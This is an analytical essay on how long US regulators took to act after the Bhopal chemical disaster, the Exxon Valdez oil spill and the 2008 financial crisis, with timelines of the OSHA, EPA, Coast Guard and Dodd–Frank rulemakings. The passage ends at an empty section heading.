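The EPA started a voluntary program in 1985 to help communities plan for chemical releases, and that November it published a list of acutely toxic substances. Congress built on this program in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which President Reagan signed on October 17, 1986, 22 months after the Bhopal disaster. Plants that held more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical had to notify their state by May 1987. The first annual inventories of hazardous chemicals were due on March 1, 1988, and local committees had to write emergency plans. The Act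 did not require plants to store less of a chemical or to make leaks less likely.

Congress passed the Act quickly partly because it required information that companies often already had, such as the safety data sheets that OSHA required for hazardous chemicals. Congress also told the EPA to adopt the agency's 1985 list unchanged within 30 days, which avoided a long dispute over which chemicals to cover. The Act was also part of a bill to renew Superfund, the toxic waste cleanup program, and Congress was under pressure to pass that bill because the tax that funded the program had expired. Companies must still file the inventories every March, and PolicyRisk's *EPA Aligns Chemical Reporting Rules With Updated OSHA Standards* puts the number of facilities affected by a 2026 update at roughly 463,000.

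### Why prevention took longer

OSHA began looking at prevention soon after Bhopal, when it investigated the American producers and users of methyl isocyanate. It found that its standards covered workers' daily exposure to chemicals and particular hazards such as flammable liquids, but not the precautions needed to prevent a large release. It could require those precautions only under the "general duty clause" of its 1970 statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards. To support a citation under this clause, OSHA had to point to standards that industry groups had written.

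The Institute leak led OSHA to try out special inspections in a small part of the chemical industry. The inspectors concluded that detailed equipment specifications would not ensure safety and would "tend to freeze technology", so they recommended a standard on how companies manage hazards instead. For the next few years, however, OSHA issued directives to its inspectors rather than proposing such a standard, while industry associations published voluntary guidance. A binding rule seems to have been possible in this period, since New Jersey passed its own law on preventing chemical catastrophes in 1986. The European Economic Community had adopted a directive on major industrial accidents in 1982, six years after a toxic release at Seveso in Italy.

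On October 23, 1989, flammable gas escaped during maintenance at a Phillips 66 plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, and exploded. OSHA counted 24 deaths and 132 injuries. It published a proposed standard on July 17, 1990, less than nine months later. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA UNVEILS CHEMICAL PROCESS SAFETY RULES* (1990) reported that the proposal would cover about 28,000 plants and 2.2 million workers. OSHA estimated the cost at $637.7 million a year and the economic benefits at $404.5 million, which it said left out some savings, such as lower insurance costs. An OSHA official told the journal that the agency could not impose interim safety measures without going through rulemaking. OSHA had been advising companies for months to start on some of the changes voluntarily.

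Congress had been trying to revise the Clean Air Act for most of the 1980s, but disputes over acid rain and smog delayed the bill, including its provisions on chemical accidents. President George H. W. Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on November 15, 1990, four months after the proposal and nearly six years after Bhopal. The amendments immediately imposed a general duty on owners of plants with extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards, design and maintain a safe plant, and limit the consequences of any release. They also ordered OSHA to issue a detailed standard within a year and the EPA to issue a separate rule by November 15, 1993.

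OSHA held hearings in Washington and Houston that produced almost 4,000 pages of testimony. In September 1991 it reopened the record for comments on a study of contract workers that it had commissioned because a contractor had been working near the Phillips release. It published the final standard on February 24, 1992, three months after its deadline. Counted from Bhopal, the standard took about as long as OSHA's average time to issue a safety or health standard, which GAO later put at more than seven years.

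The EPA acted much later. According to its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), it published its list of regulated chemicals on January 31, 1994, and its Risk Management Program rule on June 20, 1996, two years and seven months after the statutory deadline. The statute gave plants three years from the date of the rule to comply, so the EPA's delay postponed the compliance date by the same amount.

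### What the two rules require

OSHA's standard protects workers and applies to processes that contain more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Its 14 elements include written operating procedures, training, equipment inspections and a safety review before a company changes a process. The central element is the hazard analysis, in which a team identifies what could go wrong at each point in a process, what the consequences would be and which safeguards would prevent it. The standard doesn't specify which valves or alarms a company must install.

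The standard took effect on May 26, 1992, but the Virginia Department of Labor and Industry's *Program Directive 12249* (2023) describes a five-year phase-in for the hazard analyses. Companies had to rank their processes, taking account of the danger and the number of workers exposed. They had to complete at least a quarter of the analyses by May 26, 1994, half by that date in 1995, three quarters by 1996 and all of them by 1997. These deadlines did not apply to repairs. If a team found a problem, the company had to resolve it "in a timely manner" and write its own schedule for the work. Companies therefore had until twelve and a half years after Bhopal to finish looking for hazards, and some may have fixed them considerably later.

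The EPA's rule protects people outside the plant. A company must estimate how far a worst-case release could spread, coordinate with local emergency services and send the EPA a plan that summarizes its precautions. The rule has three levels of requirements. Program 1 has the fewest and covers processes with no recent accident that affected the surrounding area and no homes, schools or other public places within reach of a worst-case release. Program 3 covers most processes that fall under OSHA's standard, and its accident-prevention duties are nearly identical to OSHA's. Program 2 covers the remaining processes, often at smaller businesses, and has simpler requirements than Program 3.

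Plants had until June 21, 1999 to comply with the EPA's rule. The EPA accepted hazard analyses that companies had already done for OSHA, as the text of the rule in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis* (2024) confirms, so many large plants had less new work to do. The two rules also cover different plants because their thresholds differ, as OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements* shows. For methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, OSHA's threshold is 250 pounds and the EPA's is 10,000. A plant with two tons of it must therefore protect its workers under OSHA's standard but does not need an EPA plan for it.

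Public access to the EPA plans was controversial from the start. In 1999, the year the first plans were due, Congress restricted access to the sections on worst-case releases.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The 1990 amendments also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, an independent body modeled on the one that investigates plane crashes. It can't issue binding rules, but OSHA and the EPA must respond to its recommendations within 180 days. The Board did not open until January 1998, more than seven years after the statute and thirteen years after Bhopal.

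The main obstacle for the Board was funding. The Clinton administration was trying to shrink the government, and in 1995 it decided not to seek money for the Board and to have OSHA and the EPA jointly investigate major accidents instead. Critics objected that the two agencies would be judging their own rules and inspections. Congress eventually funded the Board for the 1998 fiscal year, after OSHA and the EPA had both written their prevention rules without it.

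### Bhopal, Phillips and the problem of attribution

The rule lag for OSHA's standard is more than seven years if Bhopal is the triggering event, and less than two and a half if it is Phillips.

| Step | Date | Time from Bhopal (December 3, 1984) | Time from Phillips (October 23, 1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-know law signed | October 17, 1986 | 1 year 10 months | Before the explosion |
| OSHA's proposal | July 17, 1990 | 5 years 7 months | 9 months |
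| Clean Air Act Amendments signed | November 15, 1990 | 5 years 11 months | 1 year 1 month |
| OSHA's final standard | February 24, 1992 | 7 years 3 months | 2 years 4 months |
| EPA's list of chemicals | January 31, 1994 | 9 years 2 months | 4 years 3 months |
| EPA's final rule | June 20, 1996 | 11 years 7 months | 6 years 8 months |
| Last OSHA hazard analyses due | May 26, 1997 | 12 years 6 months | 7 years 7 months |
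| EPA compliance date | June 21, 1999 | 14 years 7 months | 9 years 8 months |

Contemporary accounts disagree about what prompted OSHA's standard. Oil & Gas Journal wrote in July 1990 that OSHA had begun its efforts as a result of the Phillips accident, and did not mention Bhopal. OSHA put Bhopal first in its own list of recent disasters and traced the standard to the investigation that followed. The journal was wrong about when the work began, since OSHA's special inspections predated Phillips by about four years. But the Phillips accident may well explain when OSHA proposed the rule. OSHA had gone almost five years after Bhopal without proposing one, then did so within nine months of the Phillips explosion in Texas. It could hardly have written the proposal so fast without the earlier inspections and the voluntary standards that industry had developed since Bhopal.

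A regulator can also propose a rule soon after a disaster without being prompted by it. On July 5, 1990, an explosion at an ARCO plant in Channelview, Texas, killed 17 people. OSHA published its proposed rule 12 days later, but an OSHA official said the accident had nothing to do with the timing.

The EPA's rule is more closely connected to Bhopal than OSHA's is. It protects people who live near plants, as most of Bhopal's victims did, whereas the people who died at Phillips were workers. Congress also named methyl isocyanate in the 1990 amendments as one of the chemicals that the EPA had to regulate. It is therefore reasonable to count the EPA's lag from Bhopal, and OSHA's from both Bhopal and Phillips. Congress was drafting the amendments when the Phillips plant exploded, and nobody can say whether it would have ordered OSHA to write a standard without that explosion.

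### The reversals since 2017

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer warehouse in West, Texas, detonated ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules on August 1, and EPA's *Final Amendments to the Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* traces the agency's later rule changes to this order. The EPA published the changes on January 13, 2017, three years and nine months after the explosion.

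The amendments required refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers to study whether they could use safer technology. After an accident, a company would have to investigate the root causes and hire an outside auditor. However, the amendments did not add ammonium nitrate to the EPA's list of regulated chemicals. The link to West weakened further in May 2016, when federal investigators announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. Industry groups later cited this finding when they asked the EPA to reconsider.

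The amendments' main requirements were not due until 2021 or 2022, and President Trump took office a week after the amendments were published. In June 2017 the EPA postponed their effective date by 20 months. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018, and the amendments took effect that September. But on December 19, 2019, the EPA rescinded the requirements for technology studies, outside audits and root-cause investigations before any company had to comply. EPA's *Final Risk Management Program (RMP) Reconsideration Rule* kept some lesser duties, such as coordinating with local responders and holding a public meeting after an accident with effects outside the plant.

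Under President Biden, the EPA restored many of the rescinded provisions on March 11, 2024, and in some cases required plants to install safeguards as well as study them. It set most compliance dates for May 10, 2027, with updated plans due a year later, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a history of the rule by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. If those dates hold, most requirements will fall due just over 14 years after the West explosion, and the updated plans about 15 years after.

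The second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and on February 24, 2026 the EPA proposed to undo much of it. Existing plants would no longer have to study safer technology, though new ones would. The EPA would either abolish the outside audits or keep a modified version for ten years. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) adds that the EPA's public database of plants would lose its map and be searchable only by county or facility name.

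The EPA estimated that the proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year, around 70 percent of it from no longer requiring plants to adopt safer technology. It also argued for removing burdens where no specific data showed that the requirements reduced accidents. The 2024 requirements can't easily meet that test, because most are not yet due and so can't have affected accident figures. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as New Jersey, which has required similar studies for years. Opponents' evidence is also incomplete. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, cites more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at covered plants since 2004. Those figures show that accidents continued under the older rules, but not how many the 2024 additions would prevent.

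The EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The federal regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget lists the rule at the proposal stage, and Earthjustice still described the changes as a proposal on September 24. The EPA told a court in March 2025 that it aimed to finish in late 2026, a few months before the main compliance date. If the EPA adopts the proposal before that date, it will have twice required existing plants to study safer technology and then withdrawn the requirement before the studies were due.

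## Exxon Valdez and the double-hull requirement

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on August 18, 1990, so the enactment lag was 512 days, or nearly 17 months. Congress wrote the schedule for replacing older tankers into the statute, so the Act's main requirement, double hulls, did not depend on an agency's later choices as the EPA's chemical rules did. The schedule held, but it ran until January 1, 2015, nearly 26 years after the spill.

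In a single-hull tanker, one layer of steel separates the oil from the sea. A double hull has a second layer inside the first, with an empty space between them, so an accident can tear the outer layer without releasing any oil. Some older ships had only a double bottom or only double sides.

### The stalled bills

Congress had been considering oil spill bills since 1975, mostly about who should pay for a spill. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989), by the chairman of the House committee responsible for shipping, recounts their history. The House passed a bill in five of the seven Congresses before 1989 and the Senate passed its own version twice, but the two chambers never agreed on a text. They disagreed mainly over whether federal law should override the states' own liability laws and cleanup funds. The House usually wanted a single national system, while the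 Senate's 1986 bill left state law in place.

Bad luck and bad timing also contributed to the deadlock. In 1978 the Senate passed its bill ten days before the end of the session, too late for negotiations. In 1980 supporters attached the oil provisions to a hazardous waste bill, but negotiators removed them. The nickname "Superfund", first used for the oil bill, passed to the waste law. The Reagan administration opposed the idea until 1984. In 1986 Congress approved a tax to pay for an oil spill fund, but not the law needed to bring the tax into effect. Several large spills failed to break the deadlock, including the Argo Merchant off Nantucket in 1976 and the Amoco Cadiz off France in 1978.

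Proposals to change tanker design did no better. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington introduced a bill for double bottoms in January 1975. The Seattle Times' *Battle in Congress* (1989) reports that an international conference rejected a similar American proposal in 1978, which only France supported. Congress was then reluctant to make US ships bear a cost that their foreign competitors would not.

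Jones introduced the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act on March 16, 1989, eight days before the spill, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by NOAA, the federal ocean agency. Like the earlier bills, it was a liability bill. Even after the spill, the Senate rejected a double-hull requirement, by 51 votes to 48 in August 1989. It preferred to give the Coast Guard a year to study the question, after which the agency would have to require double bottoms unless it could show they were unnecessary.

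The Senate and House had both passed bills by November 1989, but their negotiators did not meet until April 1990. Crow (1990) reported in *Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that oil lobbyists had thought the delay was helping them, but that it only allowed time for more accidents. Three vessels had already spilled oil in Rhode Island, Delaware and Texas within about a day in June 1989, and others followed off California and Texas in 1990. Senators in the negotiations now proposed double hulls, and the Bush administration endorsed the idea. The industry asked Congress to wait for a scientific study due that fall, but Congress passed the final bill in early August, by 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous votes to the three June 1989 spills as well as to the Exxon Valdez.

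The long dispute over state law ended in the states' favor. Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for U.S* (1990) reported that states could impose stricter liability than the federal law and keep their own funds. Federal liability for shipowners rose from $150 to $1,200 per ton. As recently as June 1989, Jones had persuaded his committee to override state liability laws. The spills seem to have made passing a law without that override more acceptable than waiting another year for one.

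According to Oil & Gas Journal, when the scientific study appeared in 1991, its chairman, Henry Marcus of MIT, told reporters that a double hull would not have prevented the Exxon Valdez spill because the impact would have punctured both layers. The double-hull requirement therefore resembles the 1962 requirement that drugs be effective, since in both cases a disaster helped Congress pass a reform that would not have prevented the disaster.

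### New ships and the phase-out schedule

The Act required a double hull on any tanker carrying oil in US waters if the owner ordered it after June 30, 1990, or received it after January 1, 1994. The order cutoff was seven weeks before the signing, so owners could not avoid the requirement by rushing to order single-hull ships once the bill had passed. The U.S. Coast Guard (1995) published its final technical standards for double hulls in March 1995, almost six years after the spill, but shipyards had started building double-hull tankers well before then. Double-hull ships made up 4 percent of the world tanker fleet in 1990 and 10 percent in 1994, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), an assessment that Congress had called for in the Act.

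The Act phased in the requirement for existing ships, because they were difficult to convert and retiring them quickly would have disrupted world shipping. Each ship's deadline depended on its age, hull and size in gross tons, a measure of internal volume. The table shows the age at which the Act barred a ship from carrying oil in US waters. Limits for ships with a double bottom or double sides are in parentheses.

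| From January 1 | 5,000 to 14,999 gross tons | 15,000 to 29,999 gross tons | 30,000 gross tons or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 40 (45) | 40 (45) | 28 (33) |
| 1998 | 37 (42) | 34 (39) | 25 (30) |
| 2000 | 35 (40) | 30 (35) | 23 (28) |
| 2005 | 25 (30) | 25 (30) | 23 (28) |
| 2010 | Any age (30) | Any age (30) | Any age (28) |
| 2015 | Any age (any age) | Any age (any age) | Any age (any age) |

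Suppose a single-hull tanker of more than 30,000 gross tons was delivered on June 1, 1980. In January 1995 the ship was 14 years old and the age limit was 28. By January 2000 it was 19 and the limit had fallen to 23. It reached that age on June 1, 2003, and the Act barred it from then on. With double sides, its limit would have been 28, and it could have traded until June 1, 2008.

The owner could not gain those five years by adding double sides later. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Phase-out Requirements for Single Hull Tank Vessels* (2000) confirmed that the deadline depended on the hull as it was on August 18, 1990. Converting the ship fully to a double hull, however, removed it from the schedule.

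The 2010 cut-off applied to single-hull ships of any age, so it barred younger ones before they reached the age limit. A large single-hull tanker from June 1989 would have reached the 23-year limit in 2012, but the Act barred it in January 2010, when it was 20. One from late 1993, among the last that counted as existing ships, was barred at 16. In the largest size class, the cut-off shortened the working life of every single-hull ship delivered after January 1, 1987.

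Until 2015, single-hull tankers of any age were exempt from the schedule if they unloaded at the only licensed deepwater port, off Louisiana, or transferred their oil to another ship (lightering) in designated zones more than 60 miles offshore. International rules also let many older single-hull tankers trade until they were 30 if they carried less oil, so that water would flow into a damaged tank instead of oil flowing out. According to the National Research Council, this option and the exemption together had "virtually nullified" the Act's age limit for the largest tankers, which were best suited to unloading offshore.

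Other owners gained time under the size classes by reducing their vessels' tonnage. GAO's *Maritime Industry* (2000) found that the owners of 17 American-built vessels had extended their deadlines this way, by one to twelve years. Congress ended this practice, though one of the 17 got its extension afterward under a waiver. None of the extensions went beyond 2015, when the offshore exemption also ended. Existing vessels under 5,000 gross tons had until the same date to install a double hull or an equivalent system.

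### Interim rules for single-hull tankers

Because single-hull tankers could keep trading for years, Congress ordered the Coast Guard to make them safer in the meantime. The agency had 12 months, until August 18, 1991, to issue structural and operating requirements that gave as much protection as was economically and technologically feasible. Its first notice, which only asked for information, appeared on November 1, 1991, more than ten weeks after the final rule was due. A proposal followed in October 1993. Most comments on its structural measures were negative. The agency dropped those measures and divided the work into three rules (U.S. Coast Guard, *Structural Measures To Reduce Oil Spills From Existing Tank Vessels*, 1995).

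The first rule, on August 5, 1994, required ships to carry equipment for emergency lightering, which helps only after an accident. The second, on July 30, 1996, dealt with how crews operated the ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Operational Measures To Reduce Oil Spills From Existing Tank Vessels* (1996) required owners to inspect hulls more thoroughly, test how well each ship maneuvered and give officers written guidance on working together on the bridge. Before entering or leaving a port, the crew had to calculate how much water the ship would have under its keel. The agency had also proposed training requirements and minimum hours of rest, but left both out of the final rule. It said international standards already covered crew competence.

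One commenter accused the Coast Guard of intentionally delaying the rules. The agency replied only that it "notes the comment pertaining to the OPA 90 deadline". It had faced similar criticism at Senate hearings in early 1996, according to *Senate Report 104-292*. The first hearing took place in Rhode Island, less than a month after the barge North Cape ran aground there and spilled about a quarter of its four million gallons of oil. The accident may have sped up the second rule, but the Coast Guard had proposed a version of it two months earlier.

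The third rule, published on January 10, 1997, contained no structural requirements. According to Maritime Reporter's *Legislative Update* (1997), the Coast Guard had found no interim change to existing ships that was both technologically and economically feasible. It had considered adding double bottoms or double sides, keeping some outer tanks free of oil, and requiring ships to carry less. The National Research Council did not check whether the finding was correct. The Coast Guard thus finished the part of the Act that Congress had left to it more than five years late, and no single-hull tanker had to change its structure before its retirement date.

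| Step | Date | Time from the spill (March 24, 1989) |
|---|---|---|
| Act signed, new tankers need double hulls | August 18, 1990 | 1 year 5 months |
| Statutory deadline for interim rules | August 18, 1991 | 2 years 5 months |
| Rule on emergency lightering equipment | August 5, 1994 | 5 years 4 months |
| First single-hull tankers barred | January 1, 1995 | 5 years 9 months |
| Final standards for double hulls | March 10, 1995 | Nearly 6 years |
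| Rule on operating measures | July 30, 1996 | 7 years 4 months |
| Rule with no structural measures | January 10, 1997 | 7 years 10 months |
| Single-hull tankers barred, with exemptions | January 1, 2010 | 20 years 9 months |
| Last exemptions end | January 1, 2015 | 25 years 9 months |

### Oil spills after the Act

Oil spills declined soon after the Act, before the double-hull requirement could have had much effect. The National Research Council found that both the number of spills from vessels and the amount of oil spilled were historically low from 1991 to 1995. No tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons in US waters during those years, and Coast Guard records going back to 1973 showed no similar period. But the first compulsory retirements did not take place until 1995, and the main interim rules came after that.

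The council thought owners had become more aware of what a spill could cost them, and that ports and companies hiring tankers were inspecting ships more strictly. It also listed the Act's higher liability as a likely cause. Higher liability did not require rebuilding ships, so it could affect owners' behavior much sooner than the hull requirement. The council could not separate the effects of these causes, partly because the Coast Guard's data were poor.

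Senator John McCain was less cautious at a 2003 hearing, where he called the reduction in spills a direct result of the Act (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Phase-Out of Single-Hull Tank Vessels*, 2006). The Coast Guard testified that tankers spilled 9.7 gallons per million gallons shipped in 1990 and 2.7 in 1999. But comparing two single years can mislead, because one accident can dominate a year's total. In 1990, the tanker Mega Borg alone released 5.1 million gallons off Texas, according to NOAA.

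To estimate the effect of double hulls, the National Research Council compared 36 single-hull and double-hull tankers and barges in simulated accidents. It projected that replacing the whole single-hull fleet would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings and reduce the oil lost in these accidents by two thirds. They had caused about 70 percent of the oil spilled from tankers and barges over the previous 15 years, so by this projection the total would fall by a little under half. The council estimated the extra cost at about $30 billion over 20 years, or about 10 cents per barrel of oil transported.

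The benefit also depended on how the cargo tanks were arranged. Some double-hull tankers had tanks that stretched across the full width of the ship. In the council's analysis, these ships lost about twice as much oil on average as double-hull ships with divided tanks. The full-width design complied with the existing rules, and more than half of the smaller double-hull tankers in service used it.

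Because of the long phase-out, the single-hull tanker Athos I could still trade legally in 2004, 14 years after Congress required double hulls on new tankers. That year it hit a submerged anchor in the Delaware River near Philadelphia while carrying 13.6 million gallons of heavy crude, and the spill was large. *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014) contrasts this with the double-hull tanker SKS Satilla, which hit a sunken oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2009. The collision tore a huge hole in its side, but none of its 41 million gallons of oil escaped. These two accidents are consistent with the council's projection, but they don't prove that a double hull would have prevented the Athos I spill.

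### The international rules

In November 1990, three months after the signing, the United States proposed a worldwide double-hull requirement to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. Its members had rejected double bottoms in 1978, but in 1992 they amended MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, to require double hulls or an approved equivalent on large tankers ordered from July 6, 1993. The American law probably made agreement easier, since new single-hull tankers could no longer enter most US ports. The treaty was more lenient than the Act on existing ships, generally allowing them to trade until they were 30 years old. The National Research Council expected some to remain in service until 2023.

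European governments sought an earlier end to single-hull tankers after the Erika broke up off France in December 1999. The treaty's members moved the final date to 2015, under a proposal the United States helped draft. But the Coast Guard told the Senate that the United States could not join the amendment because its intermediate dates still differed from those in the Oil Pollution Act.

In November 2002 the Prestige, a 26-year-old single-hull tanker carrying about 20 million gallons of fuel oil, broke up in a storm and sank off Spain. The Act had barred it from carrying oil to US ports since January 1, 2000, when the age limit for large tankers fell to 23, but it continued to carry oil elsewhere.

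## The 2008 financial crisis and the Dodd–Frank Act

Congress set the retirement dates for single-hull tankers in the Oil Pollution Act itself, but after the 2008 financial crisis it left most such decisions to agencies. The agencies finished some of the rules years late and still have not issued one on bankers' pay that was due in April 2011. The financial crisis belongs in this comparison because regulation had lagged behind new products, as it had with new drugs and chemicals. Banks were selling securities built from bundles of risky mortgages, and according to GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), the regulatory system had not kept pace with such products for decades.

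### Rescue money and restrictions

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to use its existing emergency powers to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The House rejected a broader rescue bill on September 29, and share prices plunged. Congress passed a revised version that week, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 3, 18 days after the bankruptcy. The new law, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion. By October 28 the Treasury had bought $115 billion of shares in eight large banks.

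New restrictions on the banks took much longer. President Obama's Treasury published its proposal on June 17, 2009, and Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act on July 21, 2010, so the enactment lag was 674 days, or about 22 months. Congress took almost exactly as long to pass the right-to-know law after Bhopal. The lag is nearly three years if counted from August 2007, when losses on mortgage securities first disrupted lending between banks.

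Rescue money was easier to approve because the firms receiving it had little reason to oppose it and the Treasury could spend it without first writing detailed rules. Regulators could also restrict firms quickly where they already had the power. On September 19, 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) temporarily banned short selling, or betting that a price will fall, for about 800 financial stocks. The ban expired on October 8.

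Dodd–Frank passed the Senate by 60 to 39, with only three Republicans in favor, whereas the 1962 drug amendments and the Oil Pollution Act had passed with no votes against them. Gould and Van Loo point out that Dodd–Frank needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so it would have failed if one supporter had changed sides, even with an unusually large Democratic majority and a recent crisis.

### A law made mostly of instructions

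In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, the Yale law professor Roberta Romano counts 848 pages in Dodd–Frank and 37 in the Banking Act of 1933. Much of the act requires agencies to write rules, often by a set date. The law firm Davis Polk tracked these rules for its clients, starting from a count of about 400. The table draws on Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and its three-, four- and six-year successors. The 2015 figure is from InvestmentNews' *Dodd-Frank Act's 5th anniversary*, which cites Davis Polk, and the last row is from Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank's Seventh Anniversary* (2017).

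| Date | Rulemakings required | Finished | Deadlines passed | Still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 398 | 123 (31%) | 221 | 136 (62%) |
| July 2013 | 398 | 158 (40%) | 279 | 172 (62%) |
| July 2014 | 398 | 208 (52%) | 280 | 127 (45%) |
| July 2015 | 390 | 63% | Not given | Not given |
| July 2016 | 390 | 274 (70%) | 271 | 61 (23%) |
| July 2017 | 390 | 280 (72%) | Not given | Not given |

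The last column understates how often agencies were late, because Davis Polk counted a deadline as met once the agency had finished the rule, however late. The totals also depend partly on judgment, and Davis Polk's *Where Are We on Dodd-Frank?* calls the firm's counting "more of an art than a science". If the Act told several regulators to adopt the same rule, the firm counted one requirement per regulator. GAO started from the firm's database but counted provisions of the Act, for a total of 236. By GAO's count, agencies had finished 48 percent as of December 2012 and about 75 percent as of December 2016, so the two methods give a similar pace.

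Regulators told GAO that the rules were numerous, complex and dependent on one another. Agencies also had to coordinate with each other and with foreign regulators, which they thought improved the rules but took time. They said they had put quality ahead of deadlines, and GAO warned that some important rules might therefore take the longest.

Regulators had reason to be careful, because in 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors. The court found that the agency had not properly analyzed the rule's costs and benefits. Romano notes that the SEC had worked on that rule for well over a decade, much longer than it had for most of the rules Dodd–Frank required.

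The work almost stopped after the 2016 election. President Trump had promised to dismantle the Act, and Davis Polk reported in July 2017 that every financial regulator except the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had paused work on implementing it. Agencies had met only six more requirements in a year, and they still had not proposed rules for 80 others. Romano had warned that, because Dodd–Frank had passed largely on party lines, control of the government might change before the agencies finished, and the new leaders might apply the law very differently.

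### The Volcker rule

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks with government-insured deposits from trading securities for their own profit (proprietary trading). Dodd–Frank adopted the idea as the Volcker Rule, which also restricted banks' investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), the Columbia law professor John Coffee supports the rule but concedes that the activities it bars did not cause the 2008 crash. The rule resembles the double-hull requirement in that respect.

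The ban was difficult to define. The Act allows a bank to buy bonds because it expects customers to want them, which is called market-making, but not because it is betting that their price will rise. The two purchases can look identical, and five agencies had to agree on how to tell them apart. In their draft, they asked the public more than 750 questions, and they received over 19,000 comment letters. CU Times' *GAO Report Critical of Delayed Dodd-Frank Implementation* (2013) reported that the rule had been due by July 2012 and that regulators then expected it in the first quarter of 2013. They adopted it on December 10, 2013 and published it in the Federal Register on January 31, 2014. The rule lag, measured from Lehman's bankruptcy, was five years and four months.

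Banks originally had until July 21, 2014 to comply. The Federal Reserve moved the general deadline to July 21, 2015, and gave banks until July 2017 to bring fund investments they had made before 2014 into compliance. The Act also allowed extensions of up to five more years for funds whose assets were hard to sell. The last possible compliance date for those funds was July 21, 2022, nearly 14 years after Lehman's bankruptcy.

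In 2019 the agencies simplified the rule. They dropped the presumption that a position held for less than 60 days was proprietary, which had required the bank to show otherwise, and relaxed the paperwork for permitted trades. Coffee, writing when this was still a proposal, expected compliance to vary widely between banks. He did not expect speculative trading to return to its earlier level, because many highly paid traders had already left for hedge funds, some because they expected Dodd–Frank to limit their pay.

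### The missing rule on bankers' pay

Section 956 of the Act was supposed to produce those limits. Before the crisis, bankers could earn large bonuses for closing deals that later lost their employers billions of dollars. Coffee cites Citigroup, which lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses. Section 956 required six agencies to jointly issue a rule or guidelines by April 21, 2011, prohibiting incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets.

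The agencies published a first proposal that April, which would have delayed part of senior executives' incentive pay at the largest banks. Traders could also cause huge losses, but the draft let each large bank's board decide which traders the rule should cover. Coffee observes that a bank had every incentive to name too few. A second proposal, in 2016, set criteria for identifying these employees. At banks with more than $250 billion in assets, senior executives would have had to wait four years for 60 percent of their incentive pay. The agencies adopted neither version.

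The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC)'s *Agencies Issue Proposal on Incentive-Based Compensation* announced a third attempt at an incentive-pay rule in May 2024. Four of the six agencies joined it, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not. The FDIC withdrew in March 2025, after Republicans had gained control of its board, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC withdraws proposed rules on brokered deposits, corporate governance, executive pay* (2025). Later that year the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025).

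GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025) recommended that each agency help finish the rule, and all six agreed. In December 2025 the SEC told GAO that it considered the matter closed because it could not act alone. In early 2026 the Federal Housing Finance Agency said it would resume work when all the other agencies were willing, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had nothing to report. As of March 2026, almost 15 years after the deadline, the agencies had not finished the rule.

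| Step | Date | Time from Lehman's bankruptcy (September 15, 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue law signed | October 3, 2008 | 18 days |
| Treasury proposal | June 17, 2009 | 9 months |
| Dodd–Frank signed | July 21, 2010 | 1 year 10 months |
| Incentive-pay rule due | April 21, 2011 | 2 years 7 months |
| Volcker rule published | January 31, 2014 | 5 years 4 months |
| General Volcker compliance date | July 21, 2015 | 6 years 10 months |
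| Last possible Volcker extension ends | July 21, 2022 | 13 years 10 months |
| Incentive-pay rule still not issued | March 2026 | 17 years 6 months |

The Volcker rule also required several agencies to agree, and they did. One likely reason is that the Volcker ban was due to take effect in July 2012 whether or not the agencies had finished the rule, and banks would then need it to know which trades were legal. Section 956 had no restriction that would take effect without a rule, so until the agencies finished one, banks could pay bonuses as before, and any agency that disliked a draft could block it by doing nothing.

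From 2017 through 2022, supervisors did examine pay at 15 of the 21 large banks that GAO reviewed, and raised concerns at eight. GAO also studied three banks that failed in early 2023, one of which had paid bonuses on the day it failed. Incentives made up a median of 86 percent of executive pay at the three banks, and 83 percent at similar banks. That difference is too small to explain why the three failed, though a rule might have reduced risk-taking at all of these banks.

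### The reversals of 2014 and 2018

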